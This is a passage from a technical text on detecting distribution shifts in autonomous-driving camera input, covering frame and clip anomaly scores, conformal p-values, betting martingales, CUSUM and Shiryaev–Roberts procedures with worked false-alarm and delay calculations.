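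Ordinary SSIM isn't a true distance, so Yang and colleagues use a modified version that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This saves time during driving because the monitor can skip some comparisons. If a frame is 0.5 away from memory A, and A is 0.1 away from memory B, the frame must be at least 0.4 away from B. Once the monitor has found a memory 0.3 away from the frame, it doesn't need to compare the frame with B.

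The closest memory also helps explain an alarm, because the monitor can mark the pixels where the frame differs most from it. In one test drive, these pixels outlined a cyclist who was not in the distance network's training data. Small or distant objects are harder to detect this way. SSIM ranges from −1 to 1, so an object that covers 1% of the windows can lower the image's average similarity by at most 0.02, and ordinary differences between two normal frames may well be larger.

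### Why frame scores lose the order of events

Each score so far is computed from a single frame. Combining scores over a clip makes the monitor less sensitive to isolated odd frames, but doesn't necessarily capture how the frames change over time.

Take a normal clip of a car approaching an obstacle and play it backwards, so that the obstacle recedes. The frames are the same, so their scores are the same too, only in reverse order. If the monitor combines them with a rule f that ignores order, then for every reordering π of the w frames

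$$f\bigl(a(x_{\pi(1)}),\dots,a(x_{\pi(w)})\bigr)=f\bigl(a(x_1),\dots,a(x_w)\bigr).$$

Frames with p-values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, have a product of 0.048 whichever way the clip runs.

Suppose that the abnormal clips are exactly the normal clips with their frames rearranged. Each abnormal clip then has the same combined value as its normal counterpart, so the monitor flags the same share of both groups at any threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5. A better frame score or more training data can't improve this. If the score involves random draws, as it does with a VAE, the two clips' values can differ, but they have the same distribution, so the AUROC is still 0.5.

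The argument applies to the SVDD monitor of Cai and Koutsoukos, who point out that their combined value for a window of frames doesn't depend on the frames' order. It still partly applies to a rule that takes order into account, because such a rule can't detect when frames with equal scores are rearranged.

A frozen camera is a different case because it repeats one frame instead of rearranging several. A rule that looked for repetition could easily detect sixteen identical scores in a row, even if it ignored order. The driving monitors look for small p-values instead. If the camera freezes on a frame with a p-value of 0.4, they receive 0.4 repeatedly and raise no alarm. They raise one only if the camera happens to freeze on a frame with a small p-value, such as 0.01.

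### Scoring the motion in a clip

A score can use the order of frames if its input is a whole clip. Feng and colleagues start with optical flow, which estimates how far each point in the image moves between two frames. It assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. If I(u, t) is the brightness at position u and time t, the flow v satisfies

$$I(u+v,\,t+1)=I(u,t).$$

Seven consecutive images give six flow fields. A three-dimensional VAE, which processes height, width and time together, has one encoder for the horizontal motion and another for the vertical motion. Each has only 12 latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the flow from both sets. The score adds up the KL divergences:

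$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{12}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z_i^{h})\,\|\,p(z_i^{h})\bigr)+\sum_{j=1}^{12}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z_j^{v})\,\|\,p(z_j^{v})\bigr),$$

where h and v mark the horizontal and vertical variables.

Simulated dangerous movements, such as cars cutting in or crashing ahead, were the hardest test. With the threshold set to catch 95% of them, fewer than half of the flags were correct. Flow values in normal driving cluster tightly around zero, so Feng and colleagues replaced the standard normal reference distribution p with a much narrower one estimated from the training data. The KL divergence is unstable for such narrow distributions because it divides by their variance, so they used the Wasserstein distance instead. For two normal distributions, this distance is based on the squared differences between their means and between their standard deviations. The share of correct flags rose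 to 82.6%.

Optical flow discards most of the scenery. Feng and colleagues consider this an advantage, because driving from a town into the countryside need not trigger an alarm. That is reasonable for a monitor of dangerous movement, but a distance network trained only in towns could still fail in the countryside, and this score might give no warning. The score also becomes unreliable when visibility is close to zero, since there is hardly any motion to measure. A frozen camera produces no flow, which could pass for a car waiting at a junction, and the normal Synthia drives include such stops.

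### Predicting how a clip was altered

CODiT, the monitor of Kaur and colleagues, scores a clip by altering its timing and checking whether a network can recognise the alteration. The monitor picks one of five transformations at random: playing the clip at double speed, shuffling its frames, reversing it, reversing only its second half (which they call "periodic"), or leaving it unchanged. A network trained on normal clips of 16 frames then assigns a probability to each of the five. If g is the transformation that the monitor applied, the score is the cross-entropy error

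$$a(x)=-\ln q\bigl(g\mid g(x)\bigr),$$

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The calibration clips go through the same procedure, each with its own random transformation. The monitor repeats the test with new random transformations and combines the resulting p-values.

A frozen camera shows why this works. When all the frames are identical, none of the five transformations changes anything, so the network receives the same input and gives the same five probabilities each time. Because these probabilities add up to 1, the average score over the five transformations can't be lower than ln 5, or about 1.61, which is the score when each probability is one fifth. Normal clips score much lower if the network has learned to recognise the transformations in them. However,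 a normal clip from a car standing on an empty road also has nearly identical frames, so long stops could look suspicious unless the calibration drives contain enough of them.

For other shifts, the score rises only if the network fails to generalise. Kaur and colleagues trained it on clips of cars driving straight and tested it on clips of real cars drifting, or sliding sideways through a turn. The errors were much higher on the drifting clips for all five transformations. But a network could in principle recognise a reversed clip just as easily in an unfamiliar town or in light fog, and the score would then stay low despite the shift.

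Kaur and colleagues also varied the set of transformations, training a new network for each set and combining five p-values per clip. The AUROC values on the drift data, in percent, were as follows.

| Transformations, besides leaving the clip unchanged | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Double speed, shuffle | 84.78 |
| Reverse, shuffle | 85.47 |
| Double speed, reverse | 87.67 |
| Double speed, shuffle, periodic | 88.08 |
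| Double speed, shuffle, reverse | 88.76 |
| Double speed, reverse, periodic | 89.56 |
| Double speed, shuffle, reverse, periodic | 90.78 |

Every set of four transformations, counting the unchanged clip as one, did better than every set of three, and the full set of five did best. The choice of transformations also mattered. The best set of three came within half a point of the weakest set of four, and at both sizes the best set left out shuffling. Removing shuffling from the full set lowered the score by 1.22 points, while removing the full reversal lowered it by 2.70. Shuffling may help less because shuffled frames jump about so visibly that the network can recognise them almost as easily in a drifting clip as in a normal one. But the differences are small and the paper gives only one result per set, so some of them could come from chance variation in training.

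## Accumulating evidence over time with martingales

The standard way to combine the p-values of successive frames into one running number is to track the wealth of an imaginary bettor who wagers that the p-values differ from those of a normal drive. If this wealth grows large, the drive is probably not normal.

### Betting against uniform p-values

Suppose that on a normal drive the randomised p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on every frame. Before seeing the next p-value, the bettor chooses a betting function f, and a p-value of p then multiplies the wealth by f(p). The function has to satisfy two conditions:

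$$f(p)\ge 0,\qquad \int_0^1 f(p)\,dp=1.$$

The betting function f must be nonnegative, so that the bettor never falls into debt, and must integrate to 1 over [0, 1], so that the game is fair, with an average payoff of 1 when p is uniform. For example, f(p) = 2(1 − p) multiplies the wealth by 1.9 when p is 0.05 and by 0.2 when p is 0.9. On a normal drive the gains and losses balance on average, but a run of small p-values makes the wealth grow large.

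*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) uses Cournot's principle to justify treating wealth as evidence. Under this principle, one can be practically certain that an event with a very small probability will not happen. If it happens anyway, there is reason to doubt the assumption behind the probability.

The bettor can choose a different betting function at every frame, based on all the earlier p-values but not the earlier images. Excluding the images is necessary because, according to a result Hallberg Szabadváry cites, a martingale that uses the full data sequence almost surely stays constant under exchangeability, so it could never accumulate evidence.

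### From fair bets to a false-alarm bound

After n frames the wealth is the product of the payoffs, $S_n=f_1(p_1)\cdots f_n(p_n)$. It is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value, which takes two lines to show:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[S_{n+1}\mid p_1,\dots,p_n]&=S_n\,\mathbb{E}[f_{n+1}(p_{n+1})\mid p_1,\dots,p_n]\\&=S_n\int_0^1 f_{n+1}(p)\,dp=S_n.\end{aligned}$$

The first line only takes the known wealth out of the expectation. The second needs the p-values to be independent, so that earlier ones can't help predict the next, and uniform, so that the integral is the right average.

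Ordinary p-values, computed without randomisation, are not exactly uniform. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that they still work if f never increases with p. The expected wealth then never rises, so the process is a supermartingale and the bound below still holds. Bets on large p-values lack this guarantee. If a monitor starts with no reference data, its first ordinary p-value is always 1, so the function f(p) = 0.5 + p would always increase the wealth by 50% on that frame.

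Ville's inequality turns the martingale property into a limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

1. Let the bettor stop betting at that moment and keep the money. Every bet before it was fair, so the expected wealth after N frames is still 1.
2. Let q be the probability that the wealth reaches 1/α within those N frames. In those cases the bettor holds at least 1/α, and in all others at least 0. The expected wealth is therefore at least q/α.
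3. Since q/α can't exceed 1, q can't exceed α. This is true for every N, so it is also true for a drive of unlimited length.

With a threshold of 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid. It is far stronger than the single-frame guarantee, where a 1% threshold allows up to 720 false alarms an hour. If the monitor resets the wealth to 1 at the start of each drive, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% per drive, however long the drive lasts.

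### The power martingale

The power martingale uses the betting function

$$f(p)=\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1},\qquad 0<\varepsilon\le 1,$$

which pays more the smaller p is. A smaller ε makes the bet more aggressive, and ε = 1 means not betting at all. With ε = 0.5, the bettor breaks even at p = 0.25 and loses half the wealth at p = 1.

If ε is 0.5 and every frame has a p-value of 0.05, each frame multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√0.05, or about 2.236. The wealth reaches 55.9 after five frames and 125 after six, which passes the threshold of 100. The code example in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* uses the same ε and threshold. At 20 frames a second, six frames take 0.3 seconds, during which the car in the braking example covers about 8 m. A monitor that flagged single frames at the 1% level would not raise an alarm, because none of the six p-values is below 0.01.

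The power martingale tolerates one strange frame but not much more. A frame stranger than all 2,040 calibration images multiplies the wealth by about 22.6, which isn't enough to raise an alarm if the wealth was near 1, and about 16 ordinary frames will typically cancel the gain. But two such frames in a row multiply the wealth by 510, so a road sign that the autoencoder handles poorly for a tenth of a second could set off the alarm.

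The wealth also shrinks when nothing is wrong. Dai and Bouguelia (2018), in *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection*, explain this with the logarithm of the wealth. Since the logarithm is concave,

$$\int_0^1\ln f(p)\,dp\le\ln\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp=0,$$

and the log wealth drifts downward on a normal drive unless the bettor doesn't bet. The expected wealth is still 1, but only because a few very lucky runs balance a great many poor ones. For ε = 0.5 the average change in log wealth is −0.193 per frame, a loss of about 18%. After two seconds of normal driving the wealth is typically around 0.0004, and an alarm then takes 16 frames with a p-value of 0.05 instead of six. Restart rules exist to deal with this loss.

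### Averaging over ε

The best ε depends on how small the p-values become after a shift, which nobody knows in advance. The simple mixture divides the initial wealth evenly among all values of ε between 0 and 1 and lets each share grow or shrink separately. The total is an average of martingales, so it is a martingale too. If P is the product of the n p-values and L = −ln P, repeated integration by parts gives a closed form:

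$$S_n=\int_0^1\varepsilon^nP^{\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{n!}{L^{n+1}}\left(\frac1P-\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{L^k}{k!}\right).$$

(If every p-value is 1, then L = 0 and the integral is simply 1/(n + 1).)

The formula depends only on the number of p-values and their product, so their order makes no difference, and two frames with p-values of 0.01 and 0.25 count as much as two frames with 0.05. The monitor should store just two numbers, the count and the logarithm of the product. After 1,000 normal frames, or 50 seconds, the product itself is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

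Six p-values of 0.05 give the mixture a wealth of about 76, and a seventh raises it to 172. Using the mixture instead of choosing ε therefore delays detection by one frame in this example. The mixture improves over time because the values of ε that have produced the most wealth make up a growing share of the total.

Averaging can also combine quite different martingales. Vovk and colleagues run three at once on wine data and suggest retraining a model when any of them passes 100, which gives at most a 3% chance of a false alarm. Retraining only when the average of the three passes 100 would lower that limit to 1%, but the alarm would usually come later.

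*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) uses the name "mixture" for a weaker method. Its printed formula averages the payoff over ε separately for each p-value, so the bet never changes and wealth never shifts towards the better values of ε. With p-values of 0.05, wealth grows by a factor of about 1.78 per frame and takes eight frames to reach 100.

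### Learning the bet from earlier p-values

If the bettor knew the density ρ of the p-values after a shift, the best bet would be ρ itself. No other betting function gives a higher average growth in log wealth, since

$$\int_0^1\rho(p)\ln f(p)\,dp\le\int_0^1\rho(p)\ln\rho(p)\,dp .$$

Suppose that heavy rain makes the p-values uniform between 0 and 0.2. The ideal bet multiplies the wealth by 5 when the p-value is in that range and by 0 otherwise, so the wealth grows from 1 to 125 in three frames. The power martingale with ε = 0.5 grows by a factor of about 1.84 per frame and needs seven or eight frames on average to reach the same wealth. But if the guessed range is slightly wrong, a single p-value of 0.21 reduces the ideal bet's wealth to zero for the rest of the drive.

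The plug-in martingale estimates ρ from earlier p-values. Volkhonskiy and colleagues place a small bell curve on each of the last 100 p-values, add the curves and rescale the sum so that it integrates to 1. Because the estimate can take almost any shape, the bet can exploit p-values that cluster near zero, near one, in the middle or in several places at once. The estimate must exclude the p-value being bet on, because otherwise the bet would not be fair.

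This method adapts slowly to a shift because it bases its bets on the last 100 p-values. When a shift begins, all of them come from normal driving, so the bet is nearly flat. At 20 frames a second, the window takes five seconds to fill with new data, and the whole braking run lasts seven seconds.

Volkhonskiy and colleagues compared four bets on simulated normal data whose mean rose by one standard deviation after 200 observations. Each method had a restart rule, and they compared detection delays at a 5% probability of a false alarm before the shift. With a nearest-neighbour score, the average delay was 54 observations for the plug-in bet, 245 for their per-frame mixture, and 31 for a crude fixed bet that multiplies the martingale by 1.5 when p is below one half and by 0.5 otherwise. They write at one point that the plug-in bet did worse than the mixture, but their results show the reverse,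 and they rank the mixture last in their conclusion.

The fastest bet took 29 observations and used a density estimated beforehand from a recording with a similar shift. A developer could instead estimate the density from a simulated rainstorm. The false-alarm bound would still hold, since a bet chosen in advance is always allowed, but the speed of detection would depend on how closely real shifts resembled the simulated one.

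Dai and Bouguelia instead fit a beta distribution, which requires only the mean and variance of the earlier p-values. They also add payoffs instead of multiplying them, so the payoffs must average zero rather than one. Adding removes the steady loss on normal data, but the sum can become negative, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. A sum of fair, independent payoffs of constant size will eventually cross any fixed threshold by chance. They use the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, which limits false alarms over a fixed number of observations but not over a drive of unknown length.

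### Jumper martingales

A jumper martingale adapts faster than a plug-in bet because it has its bets ready and only moves money between them. The Simple Jumper of Vovk and colleagues has three accounts with the betting functions

$$f_\epsilon(p)=1+\epsilon\,(p-0.5),\qquad \epsilon\in\{-1,0,1\}.$$

The monitor splits its starting wealth equally among three accounts. It bets on small p-values with the first, doesn't bet with the second and bets on large p-values with the third. At every frame, it collects 1% of each account, divides the collected money equally among the three and then applies the bets. Its wealth is the sum of the three accounts.

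This bettor is cautious, so no account can grow by more than half in one frame. An isolated strange frame therefore has little effect, but a steady run of p-values of 0.05 takes 16 frames to raise an alarm instead of six. The caution reduces losses during long normal periods. In a test by Hallberg Szabadváry on shuffled wine data, a five-account version lost about eight orders of magnitude over 4,898 observations, while the power martingale with ε = 0.5 would be expected to lose about 411 orders of magnitude.

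The Simple Jumper can also gain wealth from p-values near one, which the power martingale can't. This matters for fog, which made the latent-space score of Yang and colleagues fall instead of rise. If every foggy frame had a p-value of 0.95, the power martingale would lose almost half its wealth per frame, while the Simple Jumper would raise an alarm after 16 frames, just as it would if every p-value were 0.05.

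What the Simple Jumper can't exploit is a change that leaves the average p-value at one half. Hallberg Szabadváry extends it with the shifted Legendre polynomials, a family of curves that each integrate to zero between 0 and 1. The betting function becomes

$$f_\epsilon^{(k)}(p)=1+\epsilon\,\tilde P_k(p),$$

with

$$\tilde P_1=2p-1,\quad \tilde P_2=6p^2-6p+1,\quad \tilde P_3=20p^3-30p^2+12p-1.$$

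The five accounts use ε = −½, −¼, 0, ¼ and ½. Every polynomial in the family stays between −1 and 1, so no payoff can be negative.

Degree 1 is the Simple Jumper with a finer choice of bets. Degree 2 bets on the spread of the p-values. A negative ε gains capital when they gather in the middle, and a positive ε when they gather at both ends. Degree 3 responds to skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and degree 4 to kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrates the difference with p-values that pile up at both ends but average one half. The degree-1 jumper loses capital, while the degree-2 jumper's capital grows exponentially.

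The table gives the number of frames each bettor needs to grow its capital from 1 to 100 when every frame has the same p-value. Both jumpers redistribute 1% of their capital per frame.

| Bet | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, ε = 0.5 | 6 | never | never |
| Simple mixture | 7 | never | never |
| 1.5 below one half, otherwise 0.5 | 12 | never | never |
| Simple Jumper, three accounts | 16 | never | 16 |
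| Legendre jumper, degree 2 | 21 | 29 | 21 |

The middle column resembles the output from a camera frozen on an ordinary image. A degree-2 jumper martingale would detect this in about a second and a half, even though each score is computed from a single frame. But a car waiting at a red light could cause a false alarm.

A monitor can bet on several degrees at once by multiplying their betting functions and, with three or more degrees, rescaling the product to integrate to 1. Each added degree multiplies the number of accounts. Four degrees with five values of ε each need 625 accounts, and the best one receives only 1/625 of the redistributed money. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this the jumping tax and avoids it by running one small jumper for each degree, which takes 20 accounts, and combining their average bets.

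The extra degrees helped only modestly in the test closest to a deployed monitor. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a model on white wines, then switched the incoming data to red wines, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random seeds. At a threshold of 100, the median detection delay was 86 observations with degree 1 and 83 with degrees 1 and 2, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. At a threshold of one million, the medians were 165 and 141. The switch mostly shifted the average p-value, which degree 1 already detects.

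Another choice is how much money to redistribute at each step. Hallberg Szabadváry recommends averaging five jumpers with rates between 0.01% and 100%. The jumper with the 100% rate evens out its accounts before every bet, so its gains and losses cancel and its wealth is always 1. The average can therefore never fall below one fifth. This floor has limited use because that jumper's wealth can never grow. Only the other four can raise an alarm, and they may have lost most of their wealth by the time a shift begins.

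### The classical online setting

All these martingales need p-values that are independent as well as uniform. The classical online construction provides them by adding each new observation to the reference set, so the nth observation is ranked among the first n. Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent even though each observation is reused in every later comparison.

To see why, suppose three observations have scores of 10, 20 and 30, and all six orders are equally likely. The first ordinary p-value is always 1, and the other two are as follows.

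| Order of the scores | Second p-value | Third p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 20, 10, 30 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 10, 30, 20 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 30, 10, 20 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 20, 30, 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 1 | 1 |

Each combination occurs exactly once, so the second p-value gives no information about the third. The general proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses the same idea. The p-value at time t depends on which of the first t observations came last. Later p-values depend on which observations are in that group, but not on their order. Given the group and everything that came after it, all orders within the group are equally likely, so the p-value at time t is still uniform over 1/t, 2/t and so on up to 1. The argument assumes that no scores are tied and that the score function ignores the order of its reference data. Randomised p-values handle ties and are exactly uniform.

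The monitor doesn't have to retrain its network for this. Vovk and colleagues fix the score function in advance and add new scores only to the reference list, which starts with the calibration set. A driving monitor would insert one number into a sorted list after each frame. An hour of driving would add 72,000 numbers to the original 2,040.

After a shift, the growing list eventually contains so many shifted examples that new ones no longer look unusual. In one of Vovk and colleagues' runs on wine data, the wealth stopped growing about 900 observations after the change. In driving, this would matter little for a sudden shift. Suppose that rain starts suddenly, that every rainy frame scores higher than all 2,040 calibration images, and that the rainy frames are exchangeable among themselves. The power martingale with ε = 0.5 would then keep growing for about 4,300 frames, or more than three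 and a half minutes, and would raise its alarm long before it stopped. A slow change is harder to detect because each slightly stranger frame enters the list before the next one arrives.

The driving monitors of Cai and Koutsoukos use a fixed calibration set, which makes the p-values dependent. Ville's bound requires each bet to be fair given the earlier p-values, so *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* presents its own martingale curves from a fixed calibration set only as illustrations.

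## Detecting a change that begins at an unknown moment

A test martingale is updated from the first frame, but rain can start at any frame. By the time it does, the martingale's value may have fallen close to zero over the normal frames, and the first small p-values only begin to bring it back to its starting value.

### Why a long normal drive delays the alarm

With the power bet at ε = 0.5, log wealth falls by 0.193 per normal frame on average, so after 500 normal frames (25 seconds) it is typically about −96.6. A frame with a p-value of 0.05 adds 0.805. The number of such frames it takes to reach a wealth of 100 is therefore

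$$\frac{500\times 0.193+\ln 100}{0.805}\approx 126 .$$

The alarm would take 126 frames, or 6.3 seconds, compared with six frames if the change had come at the start of the drive. Chance variation in the normal frames typically moves the 126-frame delay by about 14 frames either way. In 6.3 seconds, the car in the braking example would travel about 170 m, and the obstacle is only about 100 m away. The delay grows by about 24 frames for every 100 normal frames before the change, so after an hour of normal driving, the alarm would take more than 14 minutes.

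A better bet doesn't solve the problem. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give an example in which the bettor uses the exact density of the data after the change. Log wealth falls by an average of 0.041 per normal observation, and after the change it can rise by at most 0.459 per observation. For a long normal period, the detection delay is therefore almost certain to be at least about 9% of that period, or more than five minutes after an hour of normal video.

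The simple mixture over ε does better because some of its wealth is in martingales with ε close to 1, whose bets are very small. After 500 typical normal frames, its wealth is still about 0.05, but nearly all of it is in these martingales, which gain very little from a small p-value. The mixture then needs about 47 frames with a p-value of 0.05 to reach 100, compared with seven at the start of the drive.

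### CUSUM: restarting from the lowest point

The CUSUM procedure (short for cumulative sum) forgives the losses. It tracks

$$C_n=\max\{0,\;C_{n-1}+\ln f_n(p_n)\},\qquad C_0=0,$$

and raises an alarm when C reaches ln c, for a chosen threshold c. This is the same as dividing the current wealth by the lowest wealth so far. Since C never falls below zero, six frames with a p-value of 0.05 are enough to reach c = 100 after any normal drive, however long.

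E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954, when the main application was quality control in factories. The classical version adds up log likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each observation is under the known distributions before and after the change. A betting function is already a likelihood ratio of this kind, because the density of a uniform p-value is 1.

When C is at zero, the bettor keeps any gain but takes no loss, so the game is no longer fair. With ε = 0.5, a normal frame then raises the restarted wealth from 1 to 1.25 on average. Ville's inequality therefore no longer applies, and this CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on an endless normal drive.

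Volkhonskiy and colleagues added this cut to their inductive conformal martingale and acknowledged that its "theoretical validity is lost" as a result. Instead, they checked validity empirically with training sets of one to five observations, plotting simulated paths with and without a change. These plots don't establish a false-alarm rate for any particular threshold.

Their method is inductive only in that they fixed the score function in advance, using 200 training observations. They still ranked each new score among all the scores in the stream so far. In simulations where the mean rose by 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations, they compared the bet estimated beforehand from a similar shift with two kinds of CUSUM. One used the exact distributions before and after the change. The other, which they call an oracle, used only the fact that the data were normal with variance 1 and allowed for uncertainty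 about both means. The table gives the average delay, in observations, in detecting a change at observation 200, with a 5% probability of an alarm before the change.

| Rise in mean | CUSUM, both distributions known | Conformal, likelihood-ratio score | Conformal, nearest-neighbour score | CUSUM oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.19 | 14.14 | 28.70 | 37.78 |
| 1.5 | 3.50 | 7.24 | 10.80 | 14.62 |
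| 2 | 2.33 | 4.90 | 6.15 | 8.02 |

Volkhonskiy and colleagues call their results comparable to those of the optimal methods and "a little bit worse". This understates the gap, since the conformal delays are 2.1 to 4.6 times as long. The conformal detectors beat the oracle, but they used information that it did not. The bet came from a stream whose mean rose by one standard deviation, and the likelihood-ratio score also assumed that the new mean was probably near 1. The oracle did not assume that a rise was more likely than a fall.

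The false-alarm rate was also far too high for a car. At 20 frames a second, 200 observations last ten seconds, and a 5% chance of a false alarm every ten seconds amounts to about one false alarm every three minutes.

### Shiryaev–Roberts: summing over possible start times

CUSUM can have a guarantee of a different kind, which is easiest to prove through a related procedure. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins at every frame, and all of them place the same bets from then on. The monitor adds up their wealth. If R is the total, then

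$$R_n=f_n(p_n)\,(1+R_{n-1}),\qquad R_0=0,$$

and the alarm sounds when R reaches c. A bettor who happened to join just before the shift has lost almost nothing, so the monitor doesn't need to know when the shift began. It stores only one number.

The table shows five frames with the power bet at ε = 0.5. The shift begins at the fourth frame. The CUSUM column shows the restarted wealth rather than its logarithm.

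| Frame | p-value | Payoff | Plain martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 0.69 | 2.24 | 6.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 1.55 | 5.00 | 15.76 |

The guarantee concerns the average run length, which is the expected number of frames before a false alarm when there is no shift. If the p-values are independent and uniform on a normal drive, the average run length is at least c:

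1. Each payoff averages 1 whatever happened before, so the expected value of the next total is 1 + R. On average, the total grows by one per frame, which is the money the new bettor brings.
2. Let σ be the frame of the false alarm, and stop the process at σ or at frame N, whichever comes first. The expected total at that point equals the expected number of frames played, E[min(σ, N)].
3. If the alarm has sounded by frame N, the total is at least c. Therefore c · P(σ ≤ N) ≤ E[min(σ, N)] ≤ E[σ].
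4. If a false alarm is certain to come eventually, P(σ ≤ N) approaches 1 as N grows, which gives E[σ] ≥ c. If it isn't certain, E[σ] is infinite and the bound holds anyway.

CUSUM has the same guarantee. Its restarted wealth can reach c only if one of the individual bettors has at least c, so it can't raise an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does.

A long average run length alone would be weak protection against early false alarms. A monitor that raised a false alarm immediately on half of all drives and after 20 hours on the others would have an average run length of ten hours. Step 3 rules this out because min(σ, N) is at most N, so the probability of a false alarm within the first N frames is at most N/c. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove the same bound for a wider class of restarted procedures.

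### Thresholds and delays for a driving monitor

Suppose the developer accepts one false alarm per ten hours on average. At 20 frames a second, ten hours contain 720,000 frames, so the threshold is 720,000. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 10% in the first hour and at most 0.02% in the seven-second braking run.

When every p-value is 0.05, CUSUM takes 17 frames (0.85 seconds) to rise from zero to this threshold, and the car covers about 23 m in that time. Shiryaev–Roberts takes at most 16 frames, because its total is never below 0.5 after a normal frame. The table gives the CUSUM delay in frames for other thresholds and p-values.

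| Average run length, at least | Threshold | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 100 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 42 |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 7 | 14 | 25 | 101 |
| 10 hours | 720,000 | 9 | 17 | 30 | 121 |
| 100 hours | 7,200,000 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 142 |

A threshold of 100 limits a plain martingale to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but for CUSUM it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least five seconds. Raising the threshold to extend that guarantee from ten hours to 100 adds just three frames to the detection delay when the p-values are 0.05, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. The strength of the shift affects the delay much more. With p-values of 0.20, detection at the ten-hour setting takes six seconds, and with steady p-values of 0.25 or more, this bet never raises an alarm. In rain that builds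 up slowly, much of the delay could therefore come from the early frames that still look nearly normal.

Vovk and colleagues compared the procedures on the wine data, using 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The thresholds were 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and one million for Shiryaev–Roberts. With a score based on the distance to the nearest training example, the median delays were 29, 29 and 27 observations. These delays don't show which procedure is best, because the three thresholds give different guarantees. However, the equal delays for the plain martingale and CUSUM suggest that the plain martingale had lost about 99% of its wealth by the time the red wines began. One million observations would be almost 14 hours of video, so a procedure can have a long average run length and still quickly detect a change as obvious as this one. But the p-values before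 the change were independent because the wines were in random order, and driving frames are not in random order.

### Restart mixtures and sliding windows

A monitor can also restart its bets without giving up the limit on ever raising a false alarm. The bettor divides the initial wealth of 1 into shares w₁, w₂, … and keeps each share idle until its own frame arrives. If M(k, n) is the growth from frame k to frame n, the total is

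$$\tilde S_n=\sum_{k\le n}w_k\,M(k,n)+\sum_{k>n}w_k .$$

Idle money doesn't change and active money is in a fair game, so the total is a martingale that starts at 1. Ville's inequality applies again, so a threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

The drawback is that only a small share starts betting at the right moment. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas suggest

$$w_k=\frac{1}{\ln(e+k-1)}-\frac{1}{\ln(e+k)},$$

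which adds up to 1 and shrinks only slightly faster than 1/k. After 500 normal frames, the next share is about 1/19,500 and has to grow by a factor of almost two million. With p-values of 0.05, this takes at most 18 frames. After an hour the figure is 26, and after ten hours it is 29. Compared with CUSUM at the ten-hour setting, the stronger guarantee then costs up to 12 more frames, or about 16 m of road. The software package that *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes offers a restart mixture alongside alarms for the plain martingale, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts.

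If the monitor also averages over ε, it has to divide its wealth equally among the values of ε again at each restart. Dividing the mixture's current wealth by its lowest earlier value isn't enough, because most of the wealth is still on values of ε that give small bets. After 500 typical normal frames, that version of CUSUM takes about 35 frames to reach 100 when the p-values are 0.05, while a mixture restarted with equal shares takes seven.

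A sliding window, a cruder remedy, multiplies only the last W payoffs. The product is the wealth of one of the bettors in the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, so the window's average run length is also at least c. But W is hard to choose. Ten shifted frames with p-values of 0.05 give a product of only 3,125, so a ten-frame window couldn't reach 720,000. A 100-frame window could, but it would typically take 33 such frames because the window would still contain losses from before the shift. CUSUM avoids the choice by using whichever window length gives the largest product at each frame.

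### How fast any method can be

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also ask how short the delay can be when nobody knows the distributions before and after the change. The answer depends on the KL divergence D of the new distribution from the old one. A bettor who knew both distributions would gain D in log wealth per observation on average. To reach a threshold of c, such a bettor would need about

$$\frac{\ln c}{D}$$

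observations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method with an average run length of at least c, and the matching limit on early false alarms, can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay when c is large. They then construct a conformal method that reaches this limit without knowing either distribution. For a fixed limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the corresponding delay is about ln T/D, where T is the number of observations before the change.

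In the earlier example of heavy rain, with p-values uniform between 0 and 0.2, D is ln 5, or about 1.61. At a threshold of 720,000, the formula gives a delay of between eight and nine frames, while the power bet with ε = 0.5 needs about 22 on average. A better bet could therefore cut the delay by more than half, but only if the monitor could find that bet in time.

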